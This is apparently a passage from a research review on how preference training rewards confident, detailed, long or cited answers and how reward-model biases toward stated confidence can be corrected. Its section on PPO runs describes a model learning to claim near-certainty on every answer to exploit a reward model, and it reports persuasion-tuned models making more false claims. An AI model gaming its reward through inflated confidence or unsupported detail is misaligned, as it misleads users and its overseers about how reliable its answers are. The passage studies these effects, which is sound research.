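Raters may reject hedged texts because those texts are worse, rather than because they dislike hedging. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions and found that answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were also wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%). A rater who knew nothing about the subject could reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of a wrong answer. Counting hedges in chosen and rejected texts can't separate these explanations. An experimenter would have to show raters the same answer with and without "I think", and the reward-model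 test comes closest to doing so. Under either explanation, the problem for training remains, because a model doesn't become more accurate by learning to leave out its hedges.

Zhou and colleagues also examined when in training models start to sound overconfident. They compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: davinci, which had only pretraining; text-davinci-002, which also had supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. When asked to express their confidence, the first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. This suggests that RLHF is responsible, but the evidence is not conclusive, because Meta applied both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to the chat versions of Llama 2, and the OpenAI models may differ in other ways. The prompts also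 asked for expressions of confidence, and without such a request the nine models used them in no more than about 5% of answers. The raters' preferences can't fully explain the increase in strengtheners after RLHF, because the raters showed no preference for them.

### Preference data since 2023

Hosking et al. and Zhou et al. both worked with models from 2023. Two newer analyses cover more preference data and mostly agree that raters dislike caution.

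In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues analysed seven datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers. This small neural network breaks complex data into a few recognizable features, which a language model then described in words. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

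In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, answers with a cautious, noncommittal framing won 21 points less often. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often. But in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often, and answers that declined to take any position won 14 points less often.

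The analysis controls for length, so these losses don't simply reflect a preference for longer answers, though they could reflect a preference for more detailed ones. The HH-RLHF feature combines expressing uncertainty with failing to give a direct answer, so "I think it opened on 14 May 1931" and "I can't help with that" might both count as examples of it. Movva and colleagues also removed as many questions with objectively correct answers as they could. The losses therefore come mostly from requests for advice, opinions and creative work, and the pattern may not hold for factual questions, such as when a bridge opened.

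*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge which of two answers showed a trait more strongly, then measured how well those judgments matched users' votes. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the trait does not help predict the vote. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, making more confident statements scored 0.10 and admitting uncertainty or limitations scored −0.05. Being more factually correct scored 0.11, so confidence predicted the votes about as well as accuracy did, at least when a language model judged both traits.

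These figures don't adjust for length, and longer answers scored 0.16. They are consistent with the finding that raters don't favour strengtheners, because a plain answer would count as "more confident" than a hedged one. Findeis and colleagues found that raters in PRISM favoured confidence much as Chatbot Arena users did, which conflicts with what Movva and colleagues found for PRISM. The two research teams may have measured different things, since an answer can state facts about abortion law confidently without offering an opinion on abortion.

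### When a hedge helps the reader

In later versions of Zhou and colleagues' game, participants saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers and sounded certain only about right ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time, which shows that people can make good use of informative hedges.

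Another version made Marvin sound certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording had become accurate again. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, participants dropped to 66% but then recovered to 98%. Overconfidence therefore reduced participants' accuracy for longer than excessive caution did. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only 25 participants and the lowest-scoring fifth were removed.

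In a newer experiment, the effect of hedging depended on where the hedges were placed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a task with an AI partner and could accept or reject its contributions. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns on which the partner was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns fell only from 79% to 74%. When the hedges instead followed the partner's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 were on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by about 16 points on the wrong turns it had hedged and by about 18 points on correct turns. Neither fall was statistically significant, and hedges placed this way did not help people tell right from wrong.

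Ordinary chatbots also place their hedges poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Using the wording to sort right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have accepted three quarters of the errors. Raters therefore have a fair reason not to value hedges highly. This also suggests a vicious circle, in which raters don't reward hedges because hedges carry little information, and training then doesn't push models to hedge more accurately. People who label preference data usually compare two answers and move on, without the feedback that taught Marvin's partners how informative a hedge was.

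People's reactions also depend on language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual speakers play a similar game in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people per language pair. As in the first version of the Marvin game, participants saw only the opening of each reply. The same people relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in everyday Japanese, so listeners may take them as politeness. Participants also relied on strengtheners more in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%).

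Rathi and colleagues combined these reliance rates with the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% of the time in Japanese. Multiplying these error rates by the reliance rates gives the chance that a certain-sounding answer is wrong and a person accepts it, which is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. A reward model that learned how to score "I think" from English-speaking raters could therefore encourage the wrong amount of hedging for other users.

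Hedging doesn't always reduce trust. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which people trusted an AI adviser more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. One possible reason is that an adviser who admits some doubt seems more honest. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's trust and behaviour depended heavily on how a language model worded its uncertainty. This fits Zhou and colleagues' game, where "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "I believe it's" were 60 points apart. Raters might also come to prefer moderate hedges, but an experiment on trust doesn't show that they would choose the hedged answer in a side-by-side comparison.

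### Telling raters what to reward

Preference training does not always remove hedges. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and found that the trained model sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately, listed factors such as the ball's weight and the pumpkin's material, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led raters to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

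"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a paper from OpenAI, uses a question about a pumpkin to illustrate over-hedging. It suggests that the model over-hedged partly because raters were told to reward epistemic humility, but it doesn't report how often this happened or compare the model with one trained under different rater instructions. If the explanation is right, the same training method can push a model toward hedging or away from it, depending on what the raters are looking for. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's later RLHF model text-davinci-003 leaned toward strengtheners, which are expressions of certainty.

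Hosking and colleagues have firmer evidence that instructions change ratings. Some of their crowdworkers checked each answer for a list of errors before giving it an overall score, while others gave only the score. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores followed the marked errors more closely. So asking raters to look for false claims can make those claims affect the overall score more, although it doesn't help raters find errors they would otherwise miss.

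Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to recognize their bias against uncertainty and adding more examples of hedged language to preference datasets. They also mention swapping the labels on some existing pairs, but warn that this could introduce new biases. Rewarding every hedge could lead to more answers like the one about the pumpkin.

A better target is a match between confidence and accuracy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes instructions for an LLM judge to assess whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness. The judge treats an answer without hedges as confident. It should reward answers that are right and confident, and answers that identify exactly which part is doubtful. By this standard, "It opened in 1931, but I'm not sure of the day" would score higher than either a wrong date stated without hedges or a vague warning that the whole reply might be mistaken. However,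 the judge can only apply this standard if it can tell whether the answer is right. It may have no more information about the Ostrey Bridge than the chatbot does, in which case it can't distinguish an honest "I'm not sure" from the needless caution about the pumpkin.

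## How human raters respond to detail, length and citations

Unlike a hedge, which changes how sure an answer sounds, a detail changes what the answer claims. Raters who favour a detailed answer may also be responding to its length or its sources. In some early chatbot projects, raters favoured specific replies because the developers had told them to.

### Raters told to reward specific replies

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) evaluated Meena, a Google chatbot designed to talk about any topic. They asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If a user says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. The reply "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" makes sense and is specific.

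They added the question about specificity because a chatbot can avoid talking nonsense by being vague. To show this, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot that sounds far more like a person. But none of GenericBot's replies counted as specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so DialoGPT had the higher average across the two scores (51% to 35%).

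"Specific" here means that a reply fits the conversation, not that its claims are precise. If a user asked when the Ostrey Bridge opened, "In 1931" and "On 14 May 1931" would probably both count as specific, and "I don't know" would not. The criterion therefore penalized declining to answer but gave no extra credit for inventing a day. Crowdworkers also had to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, which meant those replies failed on specificity too. A reply with a factual error therefore lost all its credit, but only if the crowdworker noticed the error. The model reply about Federer is itself unsupported, since a chatbot does not watch tennis.

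Google trained Meena only to predict text, so these ratings measured its behaviour without shaping it. That changed with its successor, LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowdworkers label replies as sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model to predict those labels. LaMDA then generated several candidate replies, dropped the unsafe ones and ranked the rest by

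$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

The user saw only the top-ranked reply. If two candidates were equally sensible and specific, the slightly more interesting one would always rank higher. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predicted labels to pick 800,000 turns of dialogue out of 2.5 million, and fine-tuned LaMDA on them. This makes the model more likely to produce replies that raters would like, as RLHF does, though the method is different.

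Raters could assign all three of these labels without looking a claim up. Language models tend to produce plausible but wrong statements, so Thoppilan and colleagues added a measure called groundedness. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This claim is specific and interesting, but according to the dates Thoppilan and colleagues give, Miró's career had ended before Gascoigne's first solo show.

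Groundedness is the share of replies supported by an authoritative source, counting only replies that make claims about the world. A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no such claim and is excluded, so a chatbot could score well by making very few claims. A companion measure, informativeness, guards against this by measuring replies with supported claims as a share of all replies.

Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to check its claims by imitating crowdworkers who had a search tool. If three crowdworkers all knew a claim to be true, it counted as common knowledge. Otherwise they researched it and rewrote the reply to match what they found. In the Gascoigne conversation, LaMDA replaced the claim about Miró with a sourced one about her background in Japanese flower arrangement. After this training, sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims.

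Thoppilan and colleagues found that rating LaMDA's replies for being specific and interesting needed a separate check on truth. This doesn't show that rewarding specificity causes fabrication, and they attribute the false statements to the way language models generalize from their training text. Goren and colleagues point to question-answering studies, later than these two chatbots, that also told human raters and LLM judges to prefer more specific answers. A preference for detail in such data partly reflects those instructions.

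### Citations that don't support the claim

Users of public voting sites get no such instructions. On Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena, they vote between two chatbots that can search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,650 votes cast over seven weeks in spring 2025. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between the two answers, such as the difference in the number of citations. A positive coefficient means users tended to vote for the answer with more of that feature.

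Users favoured answers with more citations (coefficient 0.21). For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model label each cited web page as supporting the claim it was cited for, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. With either type, a one-unit advantage on the study's normalized scale would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

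Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so it does not show that citations caused these votes. If they did, a chatbot could attach a page about a nearby market to "14 May 1931" and gain almost as much as it would from citing the county's own records. But users also favoured longer answers (0.33), which make more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind. The analysis counted supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations together, and they mention no adjustment for length in this part of the study. Both coefficients could therefore partly reflect a preference for longer answers.

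An irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected irrelevant citations, they found invented connections, but also loosely related sources and inferences that went slightly beyond the source. The users were rewarding claims that the cited page didn't support, and some of those claims were probably true.

In another experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without web search, and turned off the search version's inline citations. Neither version had a significant lead across 544 votes, but users preferred the search version on questions that asked for a fact (p = 0.012). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that they did so because it usually gave precise dates, names and figures. Their own count supports this only weakly. Of the search version's answers to such questions, 53.8% contained precise specifics,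 compared with 41% for the other version, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Users may also have preferred the search version because it was right more often. They may well like detail even when they see no source for it, but the detail here came from a web search and was probably better supported than a guess.

Length seems to matter less when people want a single fact. The length coefficient was 0.16 for factual questions, about half its value for all questions, so a user who asks when a bridge opened may want only the date.

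Readers seem to see precise claims as needing support. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. Participants chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time. A date might therefore make a rater want a source, which would help catch invented dates if the rater opened the source. But the Search Arena votes raise the possibility that many people are satisfied just by seeing a link. Ando and Harada asked only where citations were needed, and did not have participants choose between answers.

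### Researchers who could open the sources

Specialists responded to citations differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons of answers from 23 models, made by 102 researchers. ResearchQA has only 169, all between the same two models, made by 31 annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them. Annotators in both could open the cited sources.

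Hou and colleagues estimated how each feature of an answer was related to its chance of winning, holding the other features constant. The table shows how many percentage points that chance changes when an answer's advantage on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| more varied citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| more citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| more mismatches between citations and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
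| longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| more content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

The annotators preferred more varied citations but fewer of them. These findings are compatible because Hou and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. An answer that cites eight papers once each has an entropy of 3 bits. If it cites each paper three times, it has 24 citations but the same entropy. With variety held constant, the negative figure for the number of citations applies mostly to repeats like these, which clutter an answer without adding a source.

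This makes the conflict with Search Arena smaller than it looks. Miroyan and colleagues didn't control for the variety of sources when they counted citations, so answers with more citations in their data may have drawn on more sources, which researchers also liked.

Annotators penalized answers with citation mismatches, such as a citation to source [7] when the reference list stops at 6. They can spot a mismatch without opening a source, so the penalty shows that they read the answers closely, but not that they compared the claims with the papers. Four language models that judged the same ResearchQA pairs from the same text showed no significant penalty for mismatches.

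### Whether checking removes the reward

One possible explanation is that specialists who can check the sources no longer reward unsupported material. In the formula for guessing, checking raises $d$, the share of errors that raters notice, and expertise should do the same. Raters would then reward an unsupported detail less.

The two citation studies don't establish this. Search Arena's users could also check citations, which were clickable. The researchers who voted in Hou and colleagues' study may have differed because they opened the sources, but neither analysis compares voters who opened sources with those who didn't. More importantly, Hou and colleagues never measured whether a citation supported its claim, so their voters might have rewarded irrelevant citations just as Search Arena's users did.

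Other differences between the collections and their analyses could also change the apparent effect of citations, even if both groups of voters had identical tastes. Search Arena's users asked their own questions in about 70 languages, on subjects from shopping to debugging, and only a fifth of their questions were simple factual ones. SciArena's questions concern the scientific literature. In SciArena both answers drew on the same retrieved documents, whereas Search Arena compared products with different search systems, so an answer with more citations might also have come from a better search. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length and content, and left out ties and answers without citations.

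ResearchQA is also evidence that expertise doesn't eliminate superficial preferences. Its annotators were specialists with access to the sources, and length was still the strongest predictor of their votes, at 21.4 points. Longer answers may have been better in ways that Hou and colleagues didn't measure. The researchers who voted in SciArena showed no clear preference for length, so expertise alone can't explain either result.

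Goren and colleagues provide better evidence on checking. They took answers from five language models and replaced the claims each model was unsure about with vaguer ones. An LLM judge, run three times, then compared the original and vaguer versions of 100 answers. They let the judge consult up to two web sources per pair and instructed it to weigh correctness and useful information together and to ignore length.

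The majority verdict favoured the vaguer answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. But among answers from GPT-5.2, the most capable of the five models, the original won 12 times and the vaguer version 3 times. In many of these cases the judge found the two versions about equally correct, so making the answer vaguer had removed useful information without removing an error.

The formula predicts this pattern when raters notice most errors. With the illustrative rewards used earlier, the threshold was 80% accuracy for a rater who notices every error. Detail from a model that is usually right can pass that threshold, but detail from a weaker model often falls short.

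The judge could use the web in every condition, so the experiment can't show that checking caused the preference for vaguer answers. The instruction to consider correctness may have been enough to cause it. The two versions could also differ in length and wording, not just specificity. The judge was a language model, though one person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model's majority verdict on 25. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how ordinary raters behave.

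Researchers could measure the effect of checking by showing all raters the same pairs of answers, giving a random half of the raters working links, and recording who opens them. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues were allowed to look facts up but still missed most errors, so being able to check may not help much unless raters have the time and a reason to do so.

### Longer explanations and stronger belief

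Explanations, like citations, can make an answer look well supported. Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions came from academic multiple-choice tests and trivia quizzes, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly. Most participants weren't experts in the academic subjects, so they had to rely heavily on the explanations.

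In the main experiment on length, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Each length appeared with wording that expressed low, medium and high confidence, so a difference in tone can't explain the effect.

However, the experiment doesn't separate length from detail. A longer explanation usually contains more facts and more steps of reasoning, so participants may have been responding to its content or just to its length. The answer itself stayed equally specific. In the bridge example, the comparison would be between "14 May 1931" and the same date followed by a paragraph about the builders and the opening ceremony.

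Evidence from political persuasion suggests that supplying more information can make language models less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting models to supply more information, and where they made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less factually accurate.

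In the persuasion experiments, models became more persuasive while making more false claims, which is close to the suspected effect of preference training. But the experiments don't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive. Listeners may have responded only to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims will probably run out of well-known facts and start to make mistakes. The experiments also rewarded or requested persuasion, which is a different goal from winning a rater's vote.

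### Why belief is not preference

Studies of persuasion measure what people believe after reading an answer, while preference data record which of two answers they chose. The two are related because a rater who believes a date has more reason to choose the answer that gives it. Suppose a right date is worth 1 to the rater, a wrong one −1 and the year alone 0.6. A rater who is 70% sure of "14 May 1931" values it at 0.4 and prefers the year. If a longer explanation makes the rater 85% sure, the value rises to 0.7 and the rater prefers the full date.

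A longer explanation can make an answer seem more likely to be correct than another only when the two make different claims. If both give the date 14 May and only one explains it at length, the explanation makes the date more believable in both. The rater then has no reason to think the longer answer is more correct, and may choose the shorter one because it is quicker to read.

People can also prefer an answer that doesn't change their minds. A user might like a balanced summary of a political dispute and keep the same opinion, or be swayed by a one-sided argument but vote against it for being pushy. Steyvers and colleagues' results therefore show how explanations could influence raters, but not that raters would reward longer ones. Voters in Search Arena and ResearchQA did prefer longer answers, but the votes don't establish whether this was because they believed those answers more strongly.

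### Separating detail from everything else

None of these studies isolates the effect of unsupported detail on human preference. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length but counted citations rather than unsupported detail. Steyvers and colleagues separated length from tone but not from detail. Goren and colleagues deliberately varied specificity, but they let length vary too and relied mainly on an LLM judge. A direct test of whether people prefer unsupported detail would change only the detail.

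In such a test, raters would choose between "It opened on 14 May 1931" and "It opened in the year 1931". Both sentences have six words and neither has a hedge or a citation, so they differ in little besides specificity. The researchers would use many real but obscure facts, and give the correct day in half of the pairs and a wrong day in the rest. They would randomly choose which raters could look up the answer, and would not tell raters to favour more specific answers.

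Raters could be asked to choose between an answer that gives a full date and one that gives only the year. If those who couldn't look anything up chose the full date more than half the time, and equally often whether the day was right or wrong, they would be rewarding detail regardless of whether it was true. If those who could look it up preferred the year when the day was wrong, checking would be an effective remedy. If even the raters who couldn't check preferred the year, the hypothesis would fail, at least for dates, because it depends on raters favoring detail.

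The experiment wouldn't need to be large. Detecting a 55% preference for the full date with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 780 independent comparisons in each condition. Repeated judgements by the same people or about the same facts would raise that number, but SciArena alone contains more than 12,000 comparisons.

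## What reward models learn, and attempts to correct them

Reward models are easier to test than human raters because a researcher can change a single property of an answer, compare the two scores, and cheaply repeat this thousands of times. These tests provide evidence on the second step of the chain, the claim that reward models learn to favour unsupported detail. The results are fairly consistent on confidence but conflict on detail.

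### Identical answers with different confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer. They added an instruction asking for a reply followed by a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and then put a line such as "Confidence: 2" at the end of each answer. Low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3, and high scores ran from 7 to 10. They compared the answers in four ways:

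| Test | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | chosen | rejected |
| Reversed | chosen, low confidence | rejected, high confidence |
| Chosen only | chosen, high confidence | the same text, low confidence |
| Rejected only | rejected, high confidence | the same text, low confidence |

A reward model should score a good answer higher when it expresses high confidence, and a bad answer higher when it expresses low confidence. Leng and colleagues' main examples were ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a chatbot. A chatbot trained with DPO can act as a reward model because $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives each answer an implied score.

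Both models usually preferred the chosen answer in the original pairs. In the reversed test, they picked the rejected answer far more often. When the two texts were identical, they consistently favoured the one with the higher confidence rating, even if the answer was a rejected one. All the other reward models that Leng and colleagues tested had the same bias to some degree. The bias was weaker without the instruction about confidence ratings, so the instruction may account for part of it.

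Only the number changed in the last two tests, so length, specificity and wording can't explain the result. The source of the bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so raters can't have taught the models directly that 9 is better than 2. The models may have generalized from confident wording. A simpler possibility is that they learned from ordinary text that a high number out of ten beside a piece of work usually means the work is good.

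### How training passes the bias on

Leng and colleagues also tested two chatbots before and after preference training. Llama 3 8B was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and Tulu 2 7B was trained with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones. The pattern was similar on five other tests.

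Higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues say that PPO increased the expected calibration error (ECE), but their results for Llama 3 8B show a lower ECE after PPO in nine of twelve settings (six tests, each with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning). If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with step-by-step reasoning, this gives an average confidence of 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. Accuracy rose more, from 54.8% to 73.9%, so the ECE fell. By this estimate, average confidence rose in all twelve settings, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but accuracy usually rose more. With Mistral 7B, PPO raised the ECE of direct answers on five of the six tests, each time by less than two points.

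This ordinary PPO run is a weak test of the reward model's bias because its training prompts never included the added instruction, so the reward model would seldom have had a confidence score to reward. A control run is more informative because it used the same uncorrected reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. After this run, Llama 3 8B had apparently learned to state near-certainty whatever the question. By the same arithmetic, its average confidence in its direct answers was at least 98.8% on all six tests, including GSM8K, where only 10% of those answers were right. AUROC was 0.5 on GSM8K and on a counting test, as expected from a model that gives every answer the same score.

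That is good evidence that optimization can exploit a reward model's bias toward stated confidence. The effect was smaller for Mistral 7B, whose estimated confidence on CommonsenseQA rose from 93.7% to 95.3% in the control run, while Llama's rose from 92.6% to 99.7%. The Mistral run's penalty for drifting was five times as strong (0.05 against 0.01), which fits the idea that a weaker penalty allows more exploitation. But the run also had a lower learning rate and a different reward model, so the comparison can't show whether the penalty caused the difference.

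### Two repairs for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to remove the bias. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. Each training example has a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and each answer appears once with a random high score $h$ and once with a random low score $l$. Retraining minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\Big].$$

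The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on rejected ones. Neither term compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, so the method starts from an existing reward model that can already rank answers. The examples came from twelve public datasets, about 2,500 from each. Where quality scores were available, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap between the two scores, since a rejected maths solution may reach the same result as the chosen one.

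The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the remaining text, and compares it with a running average $\Delta r$ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r-\Delta r)(s-0.5).$$

Leng and colleagues set $w=2$. Suppose the running average is 0.4. An answer that scores 1.0 then gets an adjusted reward of 1.48 if the chatbot states 90% confidence and 0.64 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.32 and 0.24, respectively. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for answers that score above the running average.

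The table gives ECE and accuracy for Llama 3 8B's direct answers, in percentage points.

| Test | ECE: PPO | ECE: PPO-M | ECE: PPO-C | Accuracy: PPO | Accuracy: PPO-M | Accuracy: PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 44.6 |
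| Object counting | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 |

Both repairs lowered ECE on every test, and accuracy changed by no more than about 2.5 points. They did much less to make the model's confidence higher on right answers than on wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE by almost three quarters, but AUROC stayed at 0.58. On TruthfulQA, it gave the lowest ECE, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.49, slightly worse than chance. The repairs seem to have worked mainly by lowering confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

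A version for DPO adds the PPO-M loss to the usual DPO loss, and it improved AUROC more. For Mistral 7B's step-by-step answers on GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and ECE fell from 41.8 to 18.9 points.

Increasing the correction strength $w$ from 0.5 to 2 improved calibration but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked out of ten, from 8.03 to 7.87. Using both corrections together worked no better than using one.

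Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C uses information about which answers are true. PPO-M rests on the assumption that a chosen answer deserves high confidence, and PPO-C on the assumption that an answer with an above-average reward does. If raters chose "14 May 1931" over "1931" for the Ostrey Bridge, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour high confidence in the invented day. Both methods match confidence to approval, which helps only where approved answers tend to be accurate. Scoring-rule rewards don't depend on that condition, because they compare stated confidence with a known right answer.

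### Hedged but correct answers

Chatbots rarely end a reply with "Confidence: 9", so a test with ordinary hedges is closer to normal use. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model from OpenAssistant. Each question had a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer appeared both plainly ("The answer is …") and with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The hedge added seven words but did not change the answer's content or specificity.

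Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank four versions of an answer, from best to worst, as correct and plain, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, and wrong and plain. All five models reversed the last two, scoring plain wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at identifying it by 22.6% on average. "I think it opened in 1931" could therefore score lower than "It opened in 1932", even though the reward model would have ranked the two years correctly without the hedge. Zhou and colleagues had found a large penalty for hedges in an older reward model, so the problem has persisted.

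A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$, before computing a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction $\mathbf p$ that represents hedging, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every new answer:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{null}}=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p.$$

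The correction made all five models more favourable to hedges and made their preferences more sensible. Each model now preferred plain answers to hedged ones when it ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged ones when it did not. This suggests that the reward models already contained some information about their own reliability, which the general penalty for hedging had obscured.

If a reward model's last step is a weighted sum $\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h$, removing $\mathbf p$ from the answer's representation $\mathbf h$ has the same effect as removing it from the weights $\mathbf w$. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only these final weights, to reduce the influence of features that include confidence, length and sycophancy. Such methods need a list of features to remove. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for candidates by generating explanations of one reward model's choices and testing them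 on altered answers. Its list of six features that a chatbot might exploit includes redundant elaboration and "quantified uncertainty".

The models that Fein and colleagues tested return a single score. An LLM judge reads both answers and follows written instructions, so it might treat a hedge differently, particularly if the instructions ask it to reward honest doubt. The same four versions of an answer would also work as a test for judges.

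### Vague answers preferred to specific ones

The evidence on specificity is less favourable to the hypothesis. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models and LLM judges respond to five features of answers, including vagueness and length. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to show more of that feature, then rewrite the results to show less. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, which prevents side effects of rewriting from counting as effects of the feature.

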